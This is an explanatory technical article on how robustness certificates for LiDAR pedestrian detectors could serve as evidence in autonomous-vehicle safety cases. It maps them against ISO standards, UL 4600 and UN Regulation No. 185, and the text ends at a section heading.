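# Certified 3D Perception in an Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Case: What the Certificates Would Have to Show

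## Safety cases, LiDAR detectors and robustness certificates

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task without a human driver. To put one on public roads, a company has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the argument concerns perception, the part of the system that uses sensor data to locate other road users. Many driverless vehicles carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and run a neural network called a detector that finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the measurements.

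Neural networks are known to change their output completely in response to input changes that would mean nothing to a person. The extent of this problem in LiDAR detectors is poorly known. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found very few studies of deliberate attacks on detectors that use LiDAR alone, and those few covered only older models. One response to the problem is a robustness certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that a detector's output on one recorded input holds under every change in a defined set. Testing covers only the changes that somebody tried, so a proof looks like very good evidence for a safety case, though its value depends on which claim it supports.

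The example used throughout is a car driving down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 40 m ahead. The car covers 13.9 m every second, so without braking it would reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes about 28 scans in that time.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's page *Safety Case* gives a standard definition of a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The claims are statements that could turn out false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians who step out". The evidence consists of test results, analyses, proofs and records from the road. The argument, which engineers used to leave out, is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*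 (2025) describes the older practice of gathering the documents that the standards require, and judges it insufficient for automated driving, where someone has to explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The tree helps reviewers spot a missing branch, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that it doesn't much help them judge whether the evidence is good enough.

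For the pedestrian, one path down the tree might read:

1. The ADS is acceptably safe on the roads and at the speeds, and in the weather and light, for which its makers designed it (its operational design domain, or ODD).
2. When a pedestrian steps out ahead of the car, perception errors lead to a collision no more often than an agreed rate.
3. In LiDAR scans from such situations, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least an agreed share of cases.

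The step from line 3 up to line 2 is the hard one. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that earlier safety-case templates left it out. One template's sample claim about the vehicle was that it would average at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Its sample claim about a component was that a camera-based detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in the template connected the two claims. Another study started from the requirement that the car stop when a pedestrian is using a crossing, and arrived at the requirement that the detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. Salay and colleagues note that the study offers no general way to get from the first kind of requirement to the second. Their own template fills the gap with strictly deductive steps, so that only the lowest-level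 claims rest on generalising from tests.

### From laser pulse to brake

The LiDAR sends out pulses in many directions and times the echoes. Each echo gives one point in space. The points from one complete scan of the surroundings, called a sweep, form a point cloud, which is an unordered set of three-dimensional coordinates, often with the strength of each echo attached. A pedestrian at 40 m returns far fewer points than one at 10 m, because the beams spread apart with distance.

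The detector takes the point cloud and produces a list of boxes. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, represents each box by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for the direction it faces. Each box also has a class label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system acts only on boxes whose score reaches a threshold. The list has no fixed length and can be empty.

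The tracker then links boxes from successive sweeps into the path of a single object, estimates the object's speed and predicts where it will go. It also bridges short gaps in detection. In the vehicle that Salay and colleagues analysed, a LiDAR detector ran at ten sweeps a second and the tracker dropped an object only after nine consecutive misses. A car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m in those nine sweeps. Bridging gaps protects a pedestrian who already has a track, but someone who has just stepped out from behind a parked van has none yet, so misses in the first sweeps directly delay the braking.

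Finally, the planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns that choice into steering and braking. In such a chain the planner never handles the point cloud, so if it receives no track of the pedestrian, it plans as if the pedestrian were not there.

### Counting errors

A frame is one sweep together with the detector's output for it. An encounter is the run of frames in which the vehicle meets one road user. For the pedestrian here, that is about 28 frames between the first step and the moment the car would arrive, or more if the car slows down. A miss, or false negative, is a frame in which the detector fails to find a road user who is present. A false detection, or false positive, is a box the detector draws where there is no road user. False detections can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, but the argument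 about the pedestrian depends mostly on misses.

To count misses, one needs a rule for when a box matches a real person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the volume that two boxes share by the total volume they occupy together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B_1,B_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cap B_2)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cup B_2)}$$

The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian is 0.6 m wide, 0.6 m long and 1.8 m high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size, 20 cm too far to the left. The boxes share 0.4 m of width and together span 0.8 m. Length and height cancel, so the IoU is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For a car 1.8 m wide, the same 20 cm error gives an IoU of 1.6/2.0 = 0.8.

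Recall is the share of road users present that the detector finds, counted per frame unless stated otherwise, so a pedestrian who appears in ten frames counts ten times. If a test set contains 200 such appearances and the detector produces a matching box for 180 of them, recall is 180/200 = 0.9. If 20 of those boxes have an IoU between 0.3 and 0.5, raising the matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers recall to 0.8 without any change to the detector. A recall figure therefore means little without its matching rule, and the usual rule may not be the one needed for safety. A pedestrian box that is 50 cm off to one side just meets the position requirement mentioned above, but its IoU is only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and most benchmarks would count it as a miss.

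### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Write *g* for the detector, *x* for one point cloud and *S(x)* for the perturbation set, the exact set of changed versions of *x* that the certificate covers. Write *φ* for the property that the output should have. A per-frame local certificate for *g* at *x* is then a guarantee that

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x),\ \varphi(g(x'))\ \text{holds.}$$

For one frame of the encounter, *S(x)* might contain every point cloud obtained by moving each point of *x* by at most 2 cm. The property *φ* might be that the output includes a box with the label "pedestrian", a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. *S(x)* contains infinitely many point clouds, so testing cannot check them all.

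What a certificate shows depends on the choice of *S* and *φ*. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that the class label stays the same when an attacker arbitrarily adds, deletes or alters up to *t* points. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of object shapes, it gave correct, certified labels for 79% of the shapes at *t* = 50. But it classifies clouds that already contain a single object, which is a different task from finding a person in a street. Requiring robustness to 50 arbitrary deletions would also make little sense at long range, where a pedestrian may return only a few dozen points. *S(x)* would then include clouds with none of the pedestrian's points left, and no detector could find the pedestrian in those.

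Huang and colleagues study a case closer to driving. They rotate or shift the vehicle in front and certify one of two properties. The first is that the system always outputs a box for the vehicle with at least a set confidence, which does not limit where the box lies. The second is that the box always keeps at least a set IoU with the true one.

A local robustness guarantee applies to a single input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast it with global robustness, under which any two inputs closer together than a fixed distance get the same output unless the model abstains on one of them. Their main complaint is that users read too much into certificates. A typical certificate for a classifier guarantees that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right, so a classifier that gives every input the same answer earns a certificate on every input. The LiDAR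 equivalent is a detector that always returns an empty list, so no perturbation can change its output even though it misses every pedestrian.

The remedy is to write the true box into *φ*, as in the example above. This is possible for a recorded test set, where human annotators have drawn the boxes, but not in live traffic, where the pedestrian's true position is unknown. A safety case can therefore use certificates to report certified recall, which is the share of road users in a test set whom the detector finds and for whom the certificate also holds. A certificate that the car computes as it drives can show only that the detector's output is stable.

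A missing certificate is also easy to misread, because most methods that scale to large networks use conservative approximations. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK* that when such a method fails to certify a frame, either the detector is fragile there or the approximation was too loose to prove it robust.

Some certificates hold with certainty and others only with a stated probability. Li and colleagues define the difference by what a method does when *S(x)* contains an input that breaks the property. A deterministic method never issues a certificate in that case, while a probabilistic method issues one with probability at most *α*, a small number fixed in advance. The probability is over the method's own random sampling. Zhang and colleagues consider this too weak for systems that classify point clouds continuously. They calculate that with *α* = 0.001, one guarantee in 1,000 is wrong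 on average. A system running at ten frames a second processes 1,000 frames in 100 seconds.

The objection is strongest for certificates computed on the road. Under Li and colleagues' definition, *α* is an upper limit that applies only to frames where the detector is in fact fragile. On a recorded test set, an error of that size would be expected to inflate certified recall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is much smaller than other sources of doubt.

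*PROVEN* (2018) uses percentages in a sense that has little to do with *α*. It treats perturbations as random, with a known distribution, and certifies the probability that they leave a classifier's answer unchanged. If that probability is 99.99%, one random perturbation in 10,000 may still change the answer. A probabilistic certificate in Li and colleagues' sense covers every member of *S(x)*, but the procedure may have issued it in error. Neither number is the probability that the car will detect a pedestrian on a future drive.

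A certificate in a safety case also has to name the software that runs in the car, because the proof may be about a different version of *g*. Engineers usually export a trained network to another format before they verify it, and the vehicle may run yet another version, with different rounding and preprocessing. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that a property can hold for the network in the proof while the deployed system runs something else.

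### Two other things called "certified"

In the car industry, certification ordinarily means that an authority has approved a product. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems. Manufacturers must now demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The carmakers' association welcomed the creation of an "ADS certification basis" at a meeting on the drafts, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union has its own type-approval for such systems and also asks manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. Such an approval is a legal decision about a type of vehicle, and a robustness certificate could be part of the evidence for it.

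The other use of "certified" comes from robotics. Many perception tasks are geometric problems, such as working out the position and orientation of a camera or an object from measured points. An algorithm solves these by minimising an error, but it can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby and still not the best overall. Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, call an algorithm certifiable if it runs in reasonable (polynomial) time and, on common inputs, returns the best overall solution with a proof that it is the best. On the worst inputs it may fail, but it must then measure how far its answer could be from the best.

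Their own solver was far too slow to run in real time. By October 2026, Chen, Eaton and Rosen (2026), in *PnP\**, could compute a camera's pose with such a proof more than ten times a second. They also note that earlier certifiable solvers for this problem had proved their answers optimal for a substitute error that was easier to minimise than the one that mattered.

A proof of optimality shows that a model fits the data as well as it can. An algorithm can find the best fit of a pedestrian model to points that came from a bush, and prove that no other fit is better. A robustness certificate is meant to cover what would happen if the points moved by 2 cm, which the proof of optimality does not. Below, "certificate" means a robustness certificate.

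### One frame against years of driving

A certificate covers one frame, a tenth of a second on one street, but the safety case has to cover everything the vehicle will meet in its working life. The million miles in the sample claim about crashes come to about 1.2 billion frames at 50 km/h and ten frames a second. Test sets are far smaller. Salay and colleagues had 1,546 suitable frames for their worked example, in which a car stands still ahead of the vehicle.

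A larger test set would narrow that gap, but each certificate would still cover a single frame, while the collision depends on the order in which misses occur during an encounter. Salay and colleagues point out that errors caused by rain may come and go independently from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by the way a car's surface reflects laser light will recur in every frame in which that car appears. The same would be true of errors caused by a pedestrian's coat that returns very little light. The 28 frames of that encounter are therefore closer to one trial than to 28 independent trials, and certificates from recordings of people in brighter clothes do not apply to it.

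## What the standards and the UN regulation ask of perception evidence

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian because a faulty memory chip has corrupted the detector's weights, because the detector was never good at finding people in dark coats, or because someone is aiming a laser at the sensor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate vehicle standards for faults, limits of performance and attacks, the last written with the engineering body SAE. A robustness certificate describes how a detector that is running as designed behaves when its input changes slightly. It is therefore most useful as evidence about limits of performance, somewhat useful for attacks and of very little use for faults.

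### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Failing to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h would ordinarily get level D, because it can kill, cars in cities meet pedestrians on almost every trip, and a driverless car has no driver to step in.

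ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a transistor wearing out. At level D, failures that violate a safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours. The standard sets no failure rate for software, because a software error is present from the day somebody writes it and causes the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return. Instead, it prescribes practices such as reviews, coding rules and tests against the requirements. At higher levels it is stricter about these practices and also recommends formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

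This works when the software can be compared with a specification. Engineers can check that the detector's code multiplies the right matrices, but nobody can write down which point clouds contain a pedestrian. A detector can miss pedestrians in 5% of frames with no hardware failure and perhaps no coding error. At ten frames a second, that is 1,800 misses for every hour in which a pedestrian is in view.

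A company could include a certificate in its software verification report as proof that one property holds near certain inputs. The certificate would not help meet the hardware targets, because its proof is about a fixed function *g*, and a flipped bit in the stored weights turns *g* into a different function. ISO 26262 also requires companies to assess how far they can trust any software tool whose malfunction could let an error through, so the safety case would need evidence about the verifier that computed the certificate as well as the certificate itself.

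### Limits of performance: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its two central terms are functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard, and triggering condition, a circumstance in a driving scenario that makes the insufficiency lead to hazardous behaviour. In the street example, the insufficiency might be that the detector needs about 15 points to recognise a person, and the triggering condition might be a coat so dark that only eight points come back from 40 m.

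The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios and change the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They first have to find the unknown ones, through long test drives, randomised simulation or analysis of what could confuse the sensors.

To decide when the risk is low enough, a company sets an acceptance criterion, for instance a maximum rate of collisions. From that it derives a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that it has met the criterion. Suppose the criterion allows *λ* collisions per hour and the collisions occur independently at a constant rate. A fleet with exactly that rate would drive *T* hours without a collision with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company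 needs a collision-free drive of length

$$T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For one collision in 10 million hours, *T* is 30 million hours, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. Any change to the software may mean starting the drive again. Few companies can do that much driving for each release, so they divide the target among scenarios and components and use simulation for part of it. Evidence from individual frames is therefore attractive.

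Certificates fit best into the evaluation of known scenarios. A developer who has recorded people stepping out from behind parked vans can use a certificate to show that the detector still finds them when every point moves by up to 2 cm. Certificates help much less with unknown scenarios. A hazard usually stays unknown because nobody has thought of its trigger, so nobody has included that trigger in the perturbation set *S(x)*. For example, a set that only moves points by up to 2 cm doesn't cover a coat that makes most of the points disappear.

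Failed certification attempts may be more useful here than successful ones. If certification fails mainly on people represented by fewer than 15 points, the developer has a possible insufficiency to investigate, though the verifier's loose approximations could also cause this pattern.

### Machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little guidance on how to train a neural network or choose its data. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, for components that use AI. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to those two standards and others. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO has already marked it for revision.

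ISO concedes in the introduction that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead sets out principles for building an argument for each project. The University of York's Richard Hawkins worked through an example for the British Standards Institution. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, also lists what the specification demands at each phase, and several of the demands bear directly on certificates:

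- Every refined safety requirement must trace back to a requirement from the surrounding system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency.
- Developers must report where the AI system meets its requirements for only part of its input space.
- They must identify differences between the development environment and the computer in the car, and evaluate how these affect the safety requirements.
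- Each test case must have pass and fail criteria, and validation must confirm that the safety requirements still hold once the AI is part of the larger system.

Certified recall belongs in the verification report, stated separately for each part of the input space it covers. If the detector reaches the required recall for pedestrians within 25 m but not beyond, the shortfall goes into the list of known insufficiencies. The team responsible for the whole vehicle can then lower the speed, add a sensor or restrict the ODD. The rule about the two environments applies to certificates as well as test results.

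The specification also has clauses on categories of evidence and on the role of quantitative targets. ISO's August 2024 draft included an example argument with "assurance claim points", which mark where an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence needs its own justification. For a certificate, one such justification would have to explain why *S(x)* matters, because a correct proof can still concern changes that never occur on the road.

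### From missed stop signs to a detector requirement

Hawkins's example is a camera-based component that finds traffic signs. It begins with a vehicle-level limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, to which Hawkins gives no value. If the limit is *M* and the car passes *N* stop signs in that distance, it may miss any one sign with probability at most *M/N*. The car sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers then consider how many detections the decision-making software needs, how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad road. The result is three safety requirements:

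- **SR1:** the component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 m.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** it places stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

SR2 presumably means that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, although a reader could take the 99% for a confidence score. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate still gives a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the object-tracking software has to filter out most false detections.

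Hawkins then replaces all three with one machine-learning requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that this trade-off traces:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\int_0^{r_{\max}} p(r)\,dr$$

Here *p(r)* is the precision at recall *r*, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold. The mean is normally over object classes. Hawkins accepts that developers have to justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, but the use case doesn't contain that calculation. The conversion from 0.90 fails for all three.

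Precision can't exceed 1, so AP can't exceed $r_{\max}$. An AP of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector can reach a recall of 0.90, but SR1 requires 0.95. For example, a detector tested on 1,000 frames, each with a stop sign within 80 m, might draw a correct box in 900, draw nothing in the other 100 and never make a false detection. Its AP of 0.90 would pass, but SR1 requires 950 detections. Raising the AP requirement to 0.95 would remove this contradiction, but it still wouldn't establish the recall at the threshold the car actually uses.

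The problem with SR2 is that precision depends on how common stop signs are in the test set. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95% of frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1% of the others. If half of 10,000 frames contain a sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, and its precision is 99%. If only one frame in a hundred contains a sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, and its precision is 49%.

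SR3 sets a limit in metres, but IoU here compares boxes in a flat image. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 75 cm sign at 80 m is about 14 pixels wide. A box one pixel too narrow still has a high IoU of 0.93, but estimating the distance from its width puts the sign 6 m too far away, five times the permitted error. Hawkins suggests calculating distances from the images to show that a box whose IoU is too low also breaks the 1.2 m limit. For safety, the converse must hold, so that any box that breaks the limit also fails on IoU. With LiDAR, by contrast, a pedestrian box can meet a position requirement but fail on IoU.

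### Failures that an average hides

Even without the conversion, SR1 averages over every distance up to 80 m. A car that approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², has to start braking 48 m before the sign. It covers the stretch from 80 m to 48 m in 2.3 seconds, or 23 frames at ten frames a second, and then takes another 6.9 seconds, or 69 frames, to stop. Three quarters of the frames that count towards SR1 therefore come after the car should have decided to stop.

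| Part of the approach | Frames | Recall | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m to 48 m, before braking | 23 | 80% | 18.4 |
| 48 m to the sign, while braking | 69 | 100% | 69 |
| Whole approach | 92 | 95% | 87.4 |

A detector can thus meet the 95% requirement while missing the sign in one frame out of five during the only part of the approach where a detection can start the braking in time. It could also miss every sign in a 6 m band beyond the braking point and still pass. Because the requirement is an average, adding close-up images to the test set raises the score without improving the detector. mAP has the same weakness, and because it is a mean over 43 kinds of sign, it could also hide a failure on stop signs.

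The use case is still a reasonable introduction to ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins presents it as a single, partial pass through a process that developers would repeat many times. But its numbers can't be reused for pedestrians, because their recall requirements have to be set separately for each distance.

### The data behind the result

A certificate starts from a recorded input, so flaws in the data also affect the certificate. The use case has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, all from German roads, for a vehicle meant for the United Kingdom. Hawkins describes how the developers remove signs that British roads don't have, drop some of the many speed-limit signs and merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class. Because too few images show heavy rain, they also add synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspect a random sample of the results.

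One data requirement is hard to meet because it calls for samples of every viable combination of six conditions. The use case has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If each of the 43 kinds of sign needs its own sample, as Hawkins's account of completeness suggests, the total is 74,304, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations can't occur, but most of the others would have at most a few examples.

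Verification uses a separate dataset, made by people who took no part in development. It includes extra images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations of conditions known to be hard for drivers, such as fog together with low light and a partly hidden sign. A company certifying a LiDAR detector would want the same separation for its frames, because developers who choose which frames to certify after seeing where the detector does well can make certified recall as high as they like.

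### Haze up to 0.5

Fog is difficult for the car's camera, so Hawkins wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence comes from DeepCert, a 2021 method by Colin Paterson and colleagues that combines tests with formal verification. It varies a condition that people recognise, such as haze, to find the level at which the network fails. The chosen network's mean average precision (mAP) stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

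The usual formula for simulated haze blends each pixel of an image *x* with a uniform fog colour *c*. The corresponding perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\{(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon c \;:\; 0\le\varepsilon\le 0.5\}.$$

Only one number varies, so the set is far easier to analyse than one in which thousands of points each move independently. The person who has to approve the car can also interpret that number. Most published certificates instead cover small changes to every pixel or point, which are hard to match to a particular kind of weather or sensor defect.

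But the same haze level corresponds to different fogs at different distances, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Under the standard law of attenuation, the haze level at distance *d* is $\varepsilon(d)=1-e^{-\beta d}$, where *β* describes how thick the fog is. Meteorologists put visibility at about 3/*β*. A haze level of 0.5 at 80 m therefore corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 m, a fairly light fog. When visibility falls to 100 m, a sign 80 m away has a haze level of 0.91. In that fog, evidence for haze levels up to 0.5 covers only signs within 23 m, less than half the distance a car at 50 km/h needs to brake gently.

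Hawkins also doesn't say which part of the reported result, a dataset-wide mAP at different haze levels, rests on formal verification and which on tests. DeepCert's title describes it as a method for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, but the component in the use case must also find the sign. A proof for a single image would show that the answer stays correct at every haze level up to some limit. Running the detector on the whole dataset at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on is ordinary testing, which leaves the levels in between unchecked. The use case doesn't report how well human drivers did on the same images either.

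The result is most useful for setting limits on where the system has to operate. Hawkins notes that if verification shows the component can't cope with thick fog, the developers may renegotiate the requirements, for instance so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to measure the fog's thickness while driving, and that measurement would need its own evidence.

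### Deliberate interference: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers them for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its main tool is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list what an attacker might target, describe how an attack could proceed, rate its potential damage and feasibility, and decide what to do about the resulting risk. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need.

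This standard plainly covers an attacker who breaks into the car's network and alters the point cloud. Attacks from outside the car are harder to classify. Someone by the roadside can fire laser pulses at the sensor to create false echoes, or put down an object shaped to confuse the detector. These are attacks because they are intentional, but they exploit a functional insufficiency that ordinary street furniture might also trigger. The teams analysing cybersecurity and functional insufficiencies therefore have to share their findings. Even if the cybersecurity team dismisses a strange object as an unlikely attack, someone still has to ask how often similar objects stand beside roads.

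Certificates suit this division well, because a guarantee for every member of *S(x)* holds whether chance or an attacker picked the member. Testing gives no such guarantee, since an attacker can look for an input that the testers never tried. The threat analysis determines how large *S(x)* must be. If it shows that affordable equipment can insert 200 false points into a sweep, a certificate like PointCert's, for up to 50 altered points, does not cover the attack, however high the certified accuracy. Certificates also do not protect against attacks that bypass the detector, such as one that deletes the pedestrian from the list of boxes before the list reaches the tracker.

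A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 155, covers cybersecurity and requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved a supplement in September 2026 that clarifies the regulation's scope.

### Formal methods: ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the certificates. It applies to neural networks in any industry and explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a network is robust. A user first defines the domain of inputs the claim covers, then the property that should hold there. One such property is stability, meaning that the output keeps a required characteristic over the whole domain. Another is sensitivity, which concerns how much the output varies within that domain. The per-frame local certificate defined earlier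 is a stability claim whose domain is *S(x)* and whose required characteristic is *φ*.

Following the standard helps a company show that it stated the claim precisely and chose a method that suits the network. A reviewer can then check whether the domain is written down and whether the tool supports every operation in the detector, including the steps that turn a point cloud into the network's input and merge overlapping boxes at the end. The standard doesn't determine how far points should be able to move, or what certified recall is enough for a car in a city. The company has to derive both from the sensor, the ODD and the vehicle's safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 is only loosely connected to this series, through ISO naming Part 1, an overview of robustness assessment, among the documents that can provide additional guidance.

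### The safety case as a whole: UL 4600

UL 4600 comes from the American standards organisation UL and reached its third edition in 2023. It starts from the safety case and is in effect a long checklist for it, whereas the ISO standards each start from a source of harm. Each clause states something the safety case must establish, then lists topics to address, which range from mandatory to recommended. The standard also lists pitfalls, or mistakes that have misled developers before. A company may deviate from many of the items if it explains why. UL 4600 sets no performance thresholds for perception, so the company must say what performance is acceptable and defend its choice. An independent assessor reviews the outcome.

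Its section on autonomy functions treats sensing, perception and machine learning in separate clauses. For perception, the developer has to define the object categories the system distinguishes, show that they suffice for the ODD and argue that the rates of missed and false detections are acceptable. For machine learning, the topics include training data quality and robustness to input variations. A certificate provides part of the evidence for robustness. For the pedestrian detector, the company would still have to explain why variation of 2 cm matters, what happens to the people in the frames it failed to certify, and whether "pedestrian" includes somebody on a scooter or in a wheelchair.

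Under UL 4600, a company should also keep checking its claims after release, using road measurements called safety performance indicators. A certificate can't serve as one because it describes recorded frames. But if a certified detector started to miss people in traffic, the company would have reason to doubt that those frames were representative.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

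None of these standards is law, but the rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 are meant to become law, by two routes. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, to which the United States is a party, and the GTR has no direct force in any country. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of a GTR, and gives written notice if it decides that it can't.

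Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet either. In June, UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice puts the earliest date for the regulation at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

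Both texts centre on the safety case. The manufacturer must use an audited safety management system and the safety case to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm commentary in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the GTR. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the GTR's other main duties as validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

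Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm commentary, points out that the draft GTR sets no single performance figure to reach. Manufacturers get similar freedom in deciding what a competent and careful driver would do. The draft amendments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* require them to explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may combine several approaches, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one is better than the others.

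A company may therefore submit certificates as evidence, but it has to persuade the assessor that they support the relevant claim in the safety case. For the pedestrian who steps out, the benchmark in that claim is a careful driver's performance over the whole encounter. A careful driver might slow down beside a row of parked vans before anybody appears, and a certificate about a detector's boxes provides no evidence of whether the car would do the same.

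Assessors will have some help from a guidance document that GRVA submitted in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence that manufacturers should supply. An earlier draft described such guidance as explanation and examples that create no new obligations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A British paper of September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. It raised the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the part on assessment.

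Further changes could reduce the use of detector certificates. Japan has proposed that the drafting group examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. Such a model need not produce boxes, so a property *φ* about a pedestrian's box may not apply to it. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's organisational processes, partly to avoid test procedures specific to AI products. GlobalAutoRegs lists both as proposals. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance that may add a chapter on safety cases.

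### Where a certificate fits

| Document | Question it puts to the developer | What a certificate can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Could a hardware or software fault cause harm? | Proof of one software property near recorded inputs; no evidence on hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Could the system cause harm although nothing has broken? | Coverage of small variations on known scenarios, and leads on possible insufficiencies |
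| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Does the AI component meet its safety requirements, and in which parts of its input space? | Certified recall by region for the verification report and the list of known insufficiencies |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Could an attacker cause harm, and how feasible is the attack? | A guarantee against every manipulation within the set, if the set matches what attackers can do |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Has the developer stated and proved the robustness property properly? | The proof itself, with its domain and property written down |
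| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Is the safety case complete, and does its argument hold? | Evidence for the item on robustness to input variation |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 (2026) | Is the ADS at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver? | Supporting evidence for a claim about the detector, several steps below the claim about the vehicle |

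## Setting recall requirements for pedestrians by distance

Whether a certified recall of 0.85 for pedestrians at 35 m is enough depends on how fast the car is going, how well it brakes and how many sweeps its tracker takes to confirm that somebody is there.

### Stopping distance

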